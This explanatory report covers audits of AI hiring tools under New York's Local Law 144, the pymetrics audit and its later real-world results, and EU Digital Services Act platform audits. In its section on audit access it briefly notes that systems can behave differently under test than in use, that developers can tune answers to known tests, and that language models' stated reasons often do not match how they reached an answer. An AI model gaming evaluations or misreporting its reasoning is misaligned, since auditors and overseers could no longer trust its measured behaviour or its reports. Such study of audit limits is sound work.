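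Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them select 50 of each. The tenth selects 50 men and 30 women, an impact ratio of 0.6. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women are selected, so the ratio is 0.96. All ten employers can publish that figure, and an applicant to the tenth could not detect the problem from it.

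Gerchick and colleagues found signs of this kind of sharing in audits of HireVue's hiring tools. The audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington, all conducted by DCI Consulting Group, seemed to repeat some of the same results. Pooling data is a plausible and lawful explanation, but readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

Another 16 per cent of the reports used test data, which under the rules means anything other than records of the tool's real use. An auditor can use test data if there aren't enough real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but DCWP hasn't defined that term or set any standard for the data. Some auditors invented applicants' scores with a random-number function. This gives every group the same chance of a high score, so if the groups are large, the ratios will tend to be near 1 even if the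 real tool rejected every woman who applied.

An audit like that tests the random-number function rather than the hiring tool. A competent person could see the problem without knowing machine learning. The failure is hard to blame on the difficulty of measuring AI, since the auditor didn't measure the AI.

Many readers nonetheless took the audits as proof of fairness. When the law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Another audit, based entirely on test data, displayed every result in green. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", although the law has no pass mark. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

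### Missing demographic data

To calculate an impact ratio, the auditor has to know each applicant's race and sex. Many applicants don't give this information, and many employers don't ask for it. In 83 per cent of the audits, it was missing for some of the applicants the tool had assessed, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city doesn't let auditors guess a person's race or sex, for instance from their name. Auditors have to leave applicants with missing data out of the calculation and report how many there were.

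Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a tool assessed *a* known members of a group and selected *s* of them, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group. If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. The researchers divide both by the highest selection rate of any group, which they hold fixed, to get the limits for the impact ratio.

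In a hypothetical audit, a tool selects 100 of the 200 applicants known to belong to one group. The group of another 100 applicants is unknown. The highest selection rate of any group is 0.55.

| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 100/200 = 0.50 | 0.91 |
| All in this group, all rejected | 100/300 = 0.33 | 0.61 |
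| All in this group, all selected | 200/300 = 0.67 | 1.21 |

The published impact ratio of 0.91 is above 0.8, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21. Among the audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data, 70 per cent of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8.

That is a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues say the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If our group makes up 40 per cent of the known applicants, it gets 40 of the 100 unknown ones, and the range for its ratio narrows to 0.76–1.06. Under this assumption, the share of ratios with a lower limit below 0.8 falls from 70 to 28 per cent.

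The true figure is probably closer to the lower estimate of 28 per cent, though the researchers doubt that people who withhold their race are typical applicants. Even at 28 per cent, the uncollected data could reverse many results.

Employers could reduce this uncertainty, because they know whether they selected an applicant even if they don't know the applicant's race. Suppose the tool selected 50 of the 100 unknown applicants. Our group's selection rate is now lowest, at 100/250, if all 50 rejected applicants and none of the selected ones belong to it, and highest, at 150/250, if the reverse is true. With the top group's rate still fixed at 0.55, the ratio must lie between 0.73 and 1.09, however the unknown applicants divide among the groups. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report selection rates for these applicants, which the law doesn't require.

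An auditor comparing how human recruiters treat each group would face the same gaps in the records, so these problems are not specific to software.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

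DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested how complaints were handled by calling 311, the city's information line, to complain about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, the firm that carried out the HireVue audits. Better call handling would help only to a limited extent, because rejected applicants rarely know what software an employer used or how much its score counted.

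DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and how the company posted the results. DCWP hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. Nobody has ruled on these potential violations, but the gap between 1 and 17 is too large for borderline cases to explain.

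The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something. The review could therefore include a company that published a flawed audit, but not one that ignored the law completely. This created a perverse incentive to ignore the law, although a weak one because DCWP was lenient.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't very reassuring given how little it had looked. It said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help with reviewing audits, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits every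 year.

But DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the cases the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the agency may enforce the law proactively but rarely does.

The agency, DCWP, has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP now has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards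 regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

These changes weaken the argument from limited resources, but they don't show that DCWP now looks for employers who failed to publish a required audit. In August 2026 the agency's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, had instructions for filing complaints but no register of audits. It still described the July 2023 start of enforcement as upcoming.

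### What the law created, and what auditors say they lack

Before the law, the public could find out very little about how hiring tools treated different groups. Employers have now published over a hundred audits, and researchers have compiled them into a public dataset. The law also created a market for a new profession. Gerchick and colleagues counted eleven auditing organisations, and employers could see that auditors approached the same task in several ways. No law requires employers to publish similar figures for their human recruiters, so an applicant who learns that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 can't compare it with the recruiters' ratio.

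Most of the known faults in these audits came to light because the law made employers publish the audits, whereas similarities between SOC 2 reports stayed hidden until a leak. This is a reasonable defence of the law as a first attempt, but a weaker defence of keeping it unchanged. The resulting data are good evidence of how companies respond to an audit requirement, but they don't reliably show whether New Yorkers face less discrimination.

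Some of the law's critics are auditors themselves. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe building software for these audits at Eticas, an auditing company. They say other cities should address problems including data requirements, the choice of demographic groups, the impact ratio and the reliability of the data. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, also by practising auditors, argues that a purely mathematical test misses some of the ways an algorithm can harm people. For example, an impact ratio for race can't reveal that a video interview tool gives low scores to people with a speech impairment. The law doesn't require any test for disability or age.

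Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the draft rules and interviewed auditors. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of that study, industry lobbying helped to narrow the definition of a covered tool. The auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed, and worried that the law's vagueness would let bad actors pick favourable data or comply in form only.

The trouble with data comes partly from how companies buy this software. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but most employers lease the tool from a vendor, which keeps the model and its training data. Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to these. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave the auditor, or a future standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm,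 what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who needs the client's permission for access isn't in a strong position to demand it.

More access could help an auditor find out why a tool selects one group less often, and what would happen if the employer changed the cut-off score. It wouldn't supply applicants' missing demographic data or make DCWP look for violations. The published audits rarely showed how much access the auditor had.

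## What an auditor can see inside a learned model: the pymetrics audit

In 2020 the start-up pymetrics, which screened job applicants with online games, let four researchers from Northeastern University read its source code and try to defeat its safeguards against bias. Few auditors of hiring software have had that much access. The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. In 2026 a different team published an analysis of how the company's models had treated millions of real applicants, and found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one position in ten.

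### How pymetrics built and tested a model

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how the system worked. Applicants played twelve games meant to reveal traits such as willingness to take risks, and the software turned their play into 64 numbers. To build a model for a job, pymetrics had 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers in that job play the same games. The model learned to distinguish these employees from a sample of other players, then scored applicants by how closely they resembled the employees.

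Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a separate group of players, usually more than 10,000, who had stated their sex and race. It then calculated the lowest group's impact ratio, once for sex and once for race. Company policy was to release only models with ratios above 0.8, so pymetrics used the four-fifths rule as a pass mark, which New York's law does not set.

### What the auditors agreed to check

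The audit covered five questions:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to both sexes and all five racial and ethnic categories?
- Do the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could an employer get a biased model past the test by supplying corrupt or dishonest data?
- Could a careless or malicious pymetrics employee release a biased model?
- Does the way pymetrics cleans its data distort the test?

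The researchers received internal manuals and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One was a blank template and seven came from work for real clients. Pymetrics itself chose five of those seven at random, and a sixth came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. Only one notebook came with the underlying data. The researchers worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics provided, and they didn't tell the company which tests they were running.

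Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 in three instalments under a contract that the audit team put online. The last payment was due within 30 days of the project's end and the final report within 60 days, so the company had to pay before it saw the result. It could review a draft for 30 days and have trade secrets removed, but it couldn't edit the findings. During the review, it could also start fixing any problems and have the report mention the fixes.

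### What the auditors found

The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the models didn't use race or sex as inputs. To answer the third question, the researchers posed as a dishonest employer and gave the system manipulated data about their "best performers". Every route through the code led to the bias test. Sometimes the system built a fair model from the bad data, and otherwise it produced no model that could be released.

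Nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the test and uploading a biased model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Wilson and colleagues thought this gave reasonable protection, because it would take two people to release a biased model on purpose.

The researchers found a possible problem in the data cleaning. When players skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, and groups also played differently, so the median might represent some groups poorly. The researchers filled the gaps in several other ways and ran the bias test again. The model still passed, even if an employer accepted only the top fifth of scores. An outsider might not have learned about these gaps by playing the games.

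### What the audit left out

Before starting, the researchers agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or pymetrics' choice of groups. They didn't check combinations of groups, such as Black women, though New York's law later required this. Wilson and colleagues explain that pymetrics was interested in these combinations, but US regulators didn't recognise them, and choosing a less accurate model to satisfy a standard outside the regulations could have led to a legal dispute.

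The audit also didn't test whether the games could identify good workers. Wilson told HR Brew, in *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), that he didn't feel qualified to judge this because he isn't a cognitive scientist. That is a reasonable limit for a computer scientist to set, but it is a large omission, because a program that picked applicants at random would normally pass the four-fifths test too.

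In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) criticised the audit for conflicts of interest. Pymetrics had funded it and supplied the criteria, and four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. They compared this with medicine, where many reviews have found that company-funded studies tend to favour the sponsor, even when the methods are rigorous.

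Wilson and colleagues say that pymetrics helped with the background, design and discussion in the paper but didn't materially write or change the audit's methods or results. The four Northeastern researchers also published their own report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. It reaches the same conclusion, although they removed the section on model training at the company's request.

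Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* was more positive about the audit, largely because it compared it with one of HireVue, a rival vendor. HireVue's auditor, the consultancy ORCAA, had relied on documents and interviews and hadn't analysed the data or models itself. HireVue told HR Brew that it had given ORCAA everything it asked for. Brookings suggests that the academics could be more thorough because they had other sources of income.

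Nothing in the published record suggests that the payment changed a finding. The company more likely influenced which questions the auditors asked. Like Facebook with PwC, pymetrics had its auditors check whether it followed its own procedure. But the four-fifths rule came from US regulators, and the auditors stated clearly what they had left out.

### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, which pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, which is above 0.8 and consistent with an earlier analysis by pymetrics.

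The researchers calculated the ratio for each position separately, because discrimination is judged job by job under US guidelines and pooled figures can hide a problem, as in New York's audits. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For Black applicants, 10.6 per cent of positions met both conditions, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figure was 5.3 per cent. These figures are adjusted for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions. Without that adjustment, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6 per cent.

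The adverse impact in these figures can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employers broke the law. About 60 per cent of applicants hadn't stated their race, and the researchers don't know how each employer used the scores. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

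The 2026 results are compatible with the audit's. The auditors had confirmed that pymetrics tested its models on a large reference group before release, but the people who apply for a particular job can differ from that group. One model could also serve several positions, and might do well overall but badly for one of them. Some of the positions may have used customised models, which the audit didn't cover. The 2026 study can't show how much each of these factors contributed to its results.

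Wilson and colleagues warned that the reference group might not represent real applicants. They were somewhat reassured by pymetrics' statement that it kept checking models after release and replaced any that failed, but they did not audit those checks. This omission mattered most, more than the payment or the choice of fairness measure. Yet *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presented the audit as a case in which every answer pointed to accountability.

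To find the problem, an auditor would have needed only the number of applicants from each group who passed or failed for each position. Those counts are much less sensitive than the source code, which wouldn't have revealed the problem. When BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covered the same platform for New York's law, the city's guidance appeared to tell auditors to merge the data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors calculate the ratio for each position instead.

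### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a model's internals from "outside-the-box" access, which is access to information about how its developer built it. The Northeastern team had a good deal of both kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
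| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Measure selection rates, change one detail and compare, look for failures by trial and error |
| White-box | The model's weights and the values it computes along the way | Calculate which inputs are likely to cause a failure, study what information the model holds, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, the developer's own test results | Trace a fault to its source, check how the developer dealt with known problems |

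With black-box access, an auditor can find failures but can't prove that there are none, because nobody can try every input. If each of the 64 numbers in a pymetrics model could take only two values, there would still be about 18 billion billion combinations, and the auditor would have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying fault. Whatever access the auditor has, a system may behave differently under test than in use.

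White-box access makes the search more efficient. The auditor can calculate how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output, then make the changes that bring the model closest to failing. With only black-box access, the auditor would have to estimate these effects from many queries.

Casper and colleagues also give an example of evidence that only white-box access can provide. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but an untested question might still reveal a difference. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a second program to guess the user's politics from the numbers inside the chatbot. If that program can't do better than chance, the chatbot probably isn't using the information. This is stronger evidence than many answers that show no difference, though a better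 program might still succeed.

But access to internals and code doesn't replace black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the system people actually face. An auditor who reads code has to trust that the company runs the same code in its product. Wilson and colleagues assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith, and watched an employee build and release a model to check that the process matched what they had seen.

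Companies often object that wider access could leak their secrets. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and point out that auditors can analyse a model on the developer's computers without copying it, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Financial auditors already handle confidential records under contracts that penalise leaks. The pymetrics audit used a similar arrangement, so the security objection is weak for a company that wants an audit.

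### How many people an outside test needs

An auditor who measures selection rates also needs enough applicants to tell a real gap from chance. To compare selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from two common choices, a significance level of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. This means the test will wrongly report a gap 5 per cent of the time when the groups have equal rates, and will detect the gap 80 per cent of the time when it is real.

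| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | about 385 |
| 25% and 20% | 0.8 | about 1,090 |
| 2% and 1.6% | 0.8 | about 17,300 |

The impact ratio is the same in all three rows, but selective employers are much harder to test. At a firm that accepts 2 per cent of applicants, the auditor has to detect a gap of four applicants in a thousand.

An audit needs more people if it compares combinations of sex and race. Two sexes and five racial categories make ten groups, so the audit would need 3,850 people at the higher selection rates and 173,000 at the lowest. The true requirement is higher because an auditor who makes many comparisons has to use a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

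Outsiders often test employers by sending fictitious applications. In the largest such study, which Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies. That is about 770 per company, or 385 per group if split evenly between two groups. Employers responded to about a quarter of the applications, so by the formula even this study would often fail to detect an impact ratio of 0.8 at a single company.

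Real records can be too few as well. A position in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications on average, but fewer than 4 per cent of applicants said they were Black, which comes to about 86 people. Bommasani and colleagues included positions with as few as 30 applicants who had stated their race. They tested each gap by calculating

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the selection rate for both groups together, and counted it as significant if z was at least 1.96. Suppose a position has 30 applicants in each of two groups and the model selects 50 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other. The impact ratio is only 0.6, but z is 1.58, so the position wouldn't count. The study may therefore have missed some badly unequal positions.

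An auditor who can run the model on stored applications avoids much of this effort. A computer can score 17,300 past applicants in very little time, whereas an outsider testing pymetrics would have had to find that many people to play twelve games. But a larger sample doesn't make up for unrepresentative applicants, as the pymetrics reference group showed.

### Why the numbers inside a model don't give reasons

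Anyone can read a model with three named weights, like the lender's model, which uses income, debt and years in a job. Wilson and colleagues describe the pymetrics models as interpretable too, and didn't need special tools to explain them.

A large language model is different because each of its weights affects answers on many subjects. An auditor with all the weights can reproduce an applicant's rejection exactly and still be unable to explain it in terms the applicant could dispute.

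Researchers have therefore developed methods that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. These methods can disagree even when the model is simple. Suppose a model rejects anyone who reacts slowly or takes large risks, and an applicant does both. One method changes a single input at a time. Correcting either trait alone doesn't change the rejection, so both get a score of zero. Another method, which uses Shapley values from game theory, adds the two traits in every order and credits whichever one triggers the rejection, so each gets half the credit. Both methods describe the model correctly, but an applicant who saw only one of the results could draw the wrong conclusion.

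Such conflicts are common in practice. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, and 84 per cent said they had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) argues that practitioners then have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust. It proposes training models so that their explanations agree more often. This might make the explanations easier to use, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

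The disagreement also gives companies some room to choose the explanation that suits them. If one method identifies an applicant's postcode as a factor and another doesn't, a lender worried about discrimination claims has a reason to prefer the second. Casper and colleagues cite research on how a dishonest developer could exploit these methods to produce innocent explanations for harmful decisions. Asking a language model to explain its answer doesn't solve the problem, because the reasons it gives often don't match how it reached the answer.

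### Interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside models. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where one of the best-known teams publishes its work, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The team has made partial progress. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the site's news feed, lists an April 2026 paper that found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence what the model writes. Anthropic researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about their own internal values in ordinary language.

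Tools like these could help an auditor find things to investigate. If one of them suggests that a hiring model is representing applicants' race, the auditor can change the names on some résumés and see whether the decisions change. A certifier would need more than that to declare the model fair, because a tool that finds nothing may have missed something.

### Language models that read résumés

Changing the names on résumés is a standard way to test for bias that also works on language models. But the result can depend on how the employer words its instructions to the model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Earlier studies had suggested that simply telling a model not to discriminate removed bias in controlled tests.

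Karvonen and Marks made the task more realistic by adding details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The models then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12 per cent in interview rates, even with the instruction not to discriminate. The researchers reduced these gaps by finding the patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and sex and neutralising them. This required white-box access, so they could do it only with models whose weights were available.

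Those models are now old, and current ones may show larger or smaller gaps. Certification is still difficult because the employer usually writes the instructions and can change them at any time. An auditor who tests one version of the instructions learns little about the next. A certificate could state which instructions it covers and which changes require a new test, much as the FDA approves some updates to medical devices in advance.

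### Software is easier to rerun than people

Models are hard to explain, but so are human decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can be more transparent than human decision-makers and so could help fight discrimination. A recruiter who rejects a woman may not know the real reason, or may not admit it. An auditor who shows the recruiter the same application again with a man's name can't be sure of getting a fresh judgement. With software, the auditor can change the name, run the application again and compare the results.

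Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, a test no researcher could have carried out with 495 recruiters. They got complete results for 939 applicants, which comes to more than 460,000 decisions. The least successful applicant passed 52 of the models.

The researchers were looking for a harm that an audit of a single employer can't detect. When many employers use the same vendor, one applicant may fail at all of them for similar reasons. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4 per cent got no recommendation, more than would be expected by chance. In the simulation, applicants needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of failing them all below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

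The argument that software is easier to test is convincing, but it depends on access and records that auditors often lack. The company must let them run the model, and it must have kept both the version that made the decision and the applicant's data. Brookings recommends requiring vendors to keep both. A language model may also give different answers to the same résumé, so the auditor has to run it several times. If a recruiter makes the final choice after seeing the software's score, the auditor can rerun only part of the decision.

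### Proofs about a hidden model

Cryptographers have developed a way to check a model without seeing it. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and the company can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. The company then runs a fairness test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the committed model passed without learning anything else about it.

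In *FairProof* (2024), Yadav and colleagues built a system of this kind for small neural networks, such as one that decides on loans. It lets a lender prove to a customer that the decision wouldn't have changed if the customer's race or sex had been different, even if some other details had also differed slightly. Unlike Wilson and colleagues, an auditor who used such proofs wouldn't have to rely on the company's good faith about which model it had tested.

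However, a proof covers only the calculation. It doesn't show that the test data are genuine, that they resemble the people who will apply, or that the company's test, such as the four-fifths rule, is the right one. Unless the company has to supply a proof with each decision, it could pass the test with one model and use another for its real decisions. In the pymetrics case, a cryptographic proof could have confirmed that each model passed the four-fifths test on the reference group, but it would not have revealed the positions where real Black applicants did worse.

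## Transparency audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

An auditor of hiring software in New York sees only what the employer or vendor agrees to show. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 removes this limit, at least in law, by requiring the largest online platforms to give an outside auditor access to their data, computer systems and offices every year. But each platform still chooses and pays its auditor.

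### What the audit covers

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each very large online platform and search engine to undergo a yearly independent audit "at its own expense", in the words of Google's (2025) response to its own audit. The European Commission designates services as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

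Auditors check dozens of duties, many of them about transparency. A platform has to:

- explain the main parameters of its recommender systems, the software that decides what each user sees, and let users change their options (Article 27)
- offer at least one version of the feed that isn't based on profiling the user (Article 38)
- keep a public archive of advertisements (Article 39)
- publish figures on its content moderation (Articles 15, 24 and 42)

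It also has to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections (Articles 34 and 35).

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. An auditor needs "reasonable assurance" for each conclusion, meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. The platform must check that the auditor is independent, for instance that it hasn't sold consulting on the same systems. The platform may not influence the auditor's methods. The auditor must always analyse the relevant algorithms, but needs to test them only if it has reasonable doubts or thinks tests are necessary. Tests can include simulated environments and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

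The conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance has to explain why.

The auditor's criteria have to draw on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor itself. If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor doubts the benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". On one reading of these rules, if a platform defines "promptly" as within a week and always meets that deadline, the auditor can recommend a shorter one but can't fail the platform. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, rejects that reading. He argues that the platform's benchmarks can supply the metrics, but the auditor has to decide what the law requires, because otherwise the audit checks compliance with the platform's interpretation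 of the law.

### The results so far

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in late 2024. The consultancy FTI audited X, formerly Twitter. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) classes 16 of the 19 first-round reports as negative overall, while Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18. In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 were negative. The pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

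These totals make the platforms look worse than the individual conclusions do. In the second round, only 6 per cent of conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11 per cent. If a platform had 50 duties and failed each one independently with a probability of 6 per cent, its chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

An overall negative opinion therefore tells readers very little, and they need to look at the separate duties. KPMG gives these shares of negative conclusions:

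| Duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it (Article 16(5)) | 15% | 43% |
| Publish figures on disputes and suspensions (Article 24(1)) | 36% | 24% |
| Give priority to reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers" (Article 22(1)) | 0% | 23% |
| Publish figures on content moderation (Article 15(1)) | 31% | 22% |
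| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | 22% | 0% |

Auditors were strictest where they could check a record, such as whether a notice went out on time. On the much vaguer duty to identify and assess systemic risks, only 5 per cent of second-round conclusions were negative, although 45 per cent came with comments.

KPMG describes the overall trend as steady improvement. That may be right, since platforms had a year to fix known faults, but KPMG is one of the auditors. Its overall percentages also leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so the results can look better when an auditor refuses to reach one.

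The third round of reports was still coming out at the start of December 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). In one of the new reports, FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would push people to less safe sites.

### Why auditors declined to conclude

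When the law gave auditors no benchmark, they usually adopted the platform's definition rather than refusing to reach a conclusion. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook starts with a 24-hour block after seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no instance in which EY challenged one of Facebook's definitions.

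Most of the refusals were due to pending Commission investigations. In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions under investigation for Facebook because the Commission might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. The European Contact Group, a coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had recommended this approach. Holznagel sees no legal basis for it, and EY said that Meta had cooperated fully. An auditor can still examine the evidence it has during an investigation, although it may reasonably worry about contradicting a regulator with more evidence. A second opinion would be most useful on the duties under investigation.

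FTI showed that an auditor could judge X's risk assessments despite an open investigation, and found that X had failed parts of Articles 34 and 35. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these articles, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty. For the second round it hired BDO, another member of the coalition, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert (2025) points out in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the DSA doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and that other EU rules even require rotation. Still, X's switch looks a lot like opinion shopping, because X replaced the only auditor that had failed a platform on these duties with one that it could expect to withhold judgement.

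The right of access also achieved less than one might hope. EY inspected code and documents for YouTube's recommender system and confirmed that the main parameters matched the published list. But EY wrote that it was giving no opinion or assurance of any kind about how YouTube designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports.

### One finding, from duty to opinion

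Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users choose and change how the recommender system works for them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors tested compliance with this duty on four platforms in the first round of audits.

On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the setting existed and that users could reach it easily, and both platforms passed. YouTube passed too. There, EY also compared the recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the options had an effect, but didn't report how large it was.

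For TikTok, KPMG had the harder task of checking whether the options had changed the recommendations properly throughout the audit period. TikTok had kept changing its recommender systems, and KPMG couldn't get enough evidence to assess all the changes. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor acknowledged such limits. TikTok's setting may therefore have worked as well as YouTube's. Under the delegated regulation, a negative conclusion means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the platform did not comply, so when evidence is missing, declining to reach a conclusion would seem more fitting.

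Solarova and colleagues propose testing platforms with simulated users. For this duty, an auditor could create two sets of accounts that watch the same football videos, then turn off personalisation in one set. If football's share of the recommendations falls from 60 to 10 per cent in that set and stays at 60 in the other, the setting clearly has an effect. Repeating the test every month would solve most of KPMG's problem, but somebody would still have to decide how large a change is enough.

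Checking that the setting exists can also miss obvious faults. Campaigners complained that Facebook's and Instagram's option to avoid profiling was "non-sticky", meaning the user's choice didn't last. According to Holznagel, EY did not mention this as a problem.

### What the Commission found

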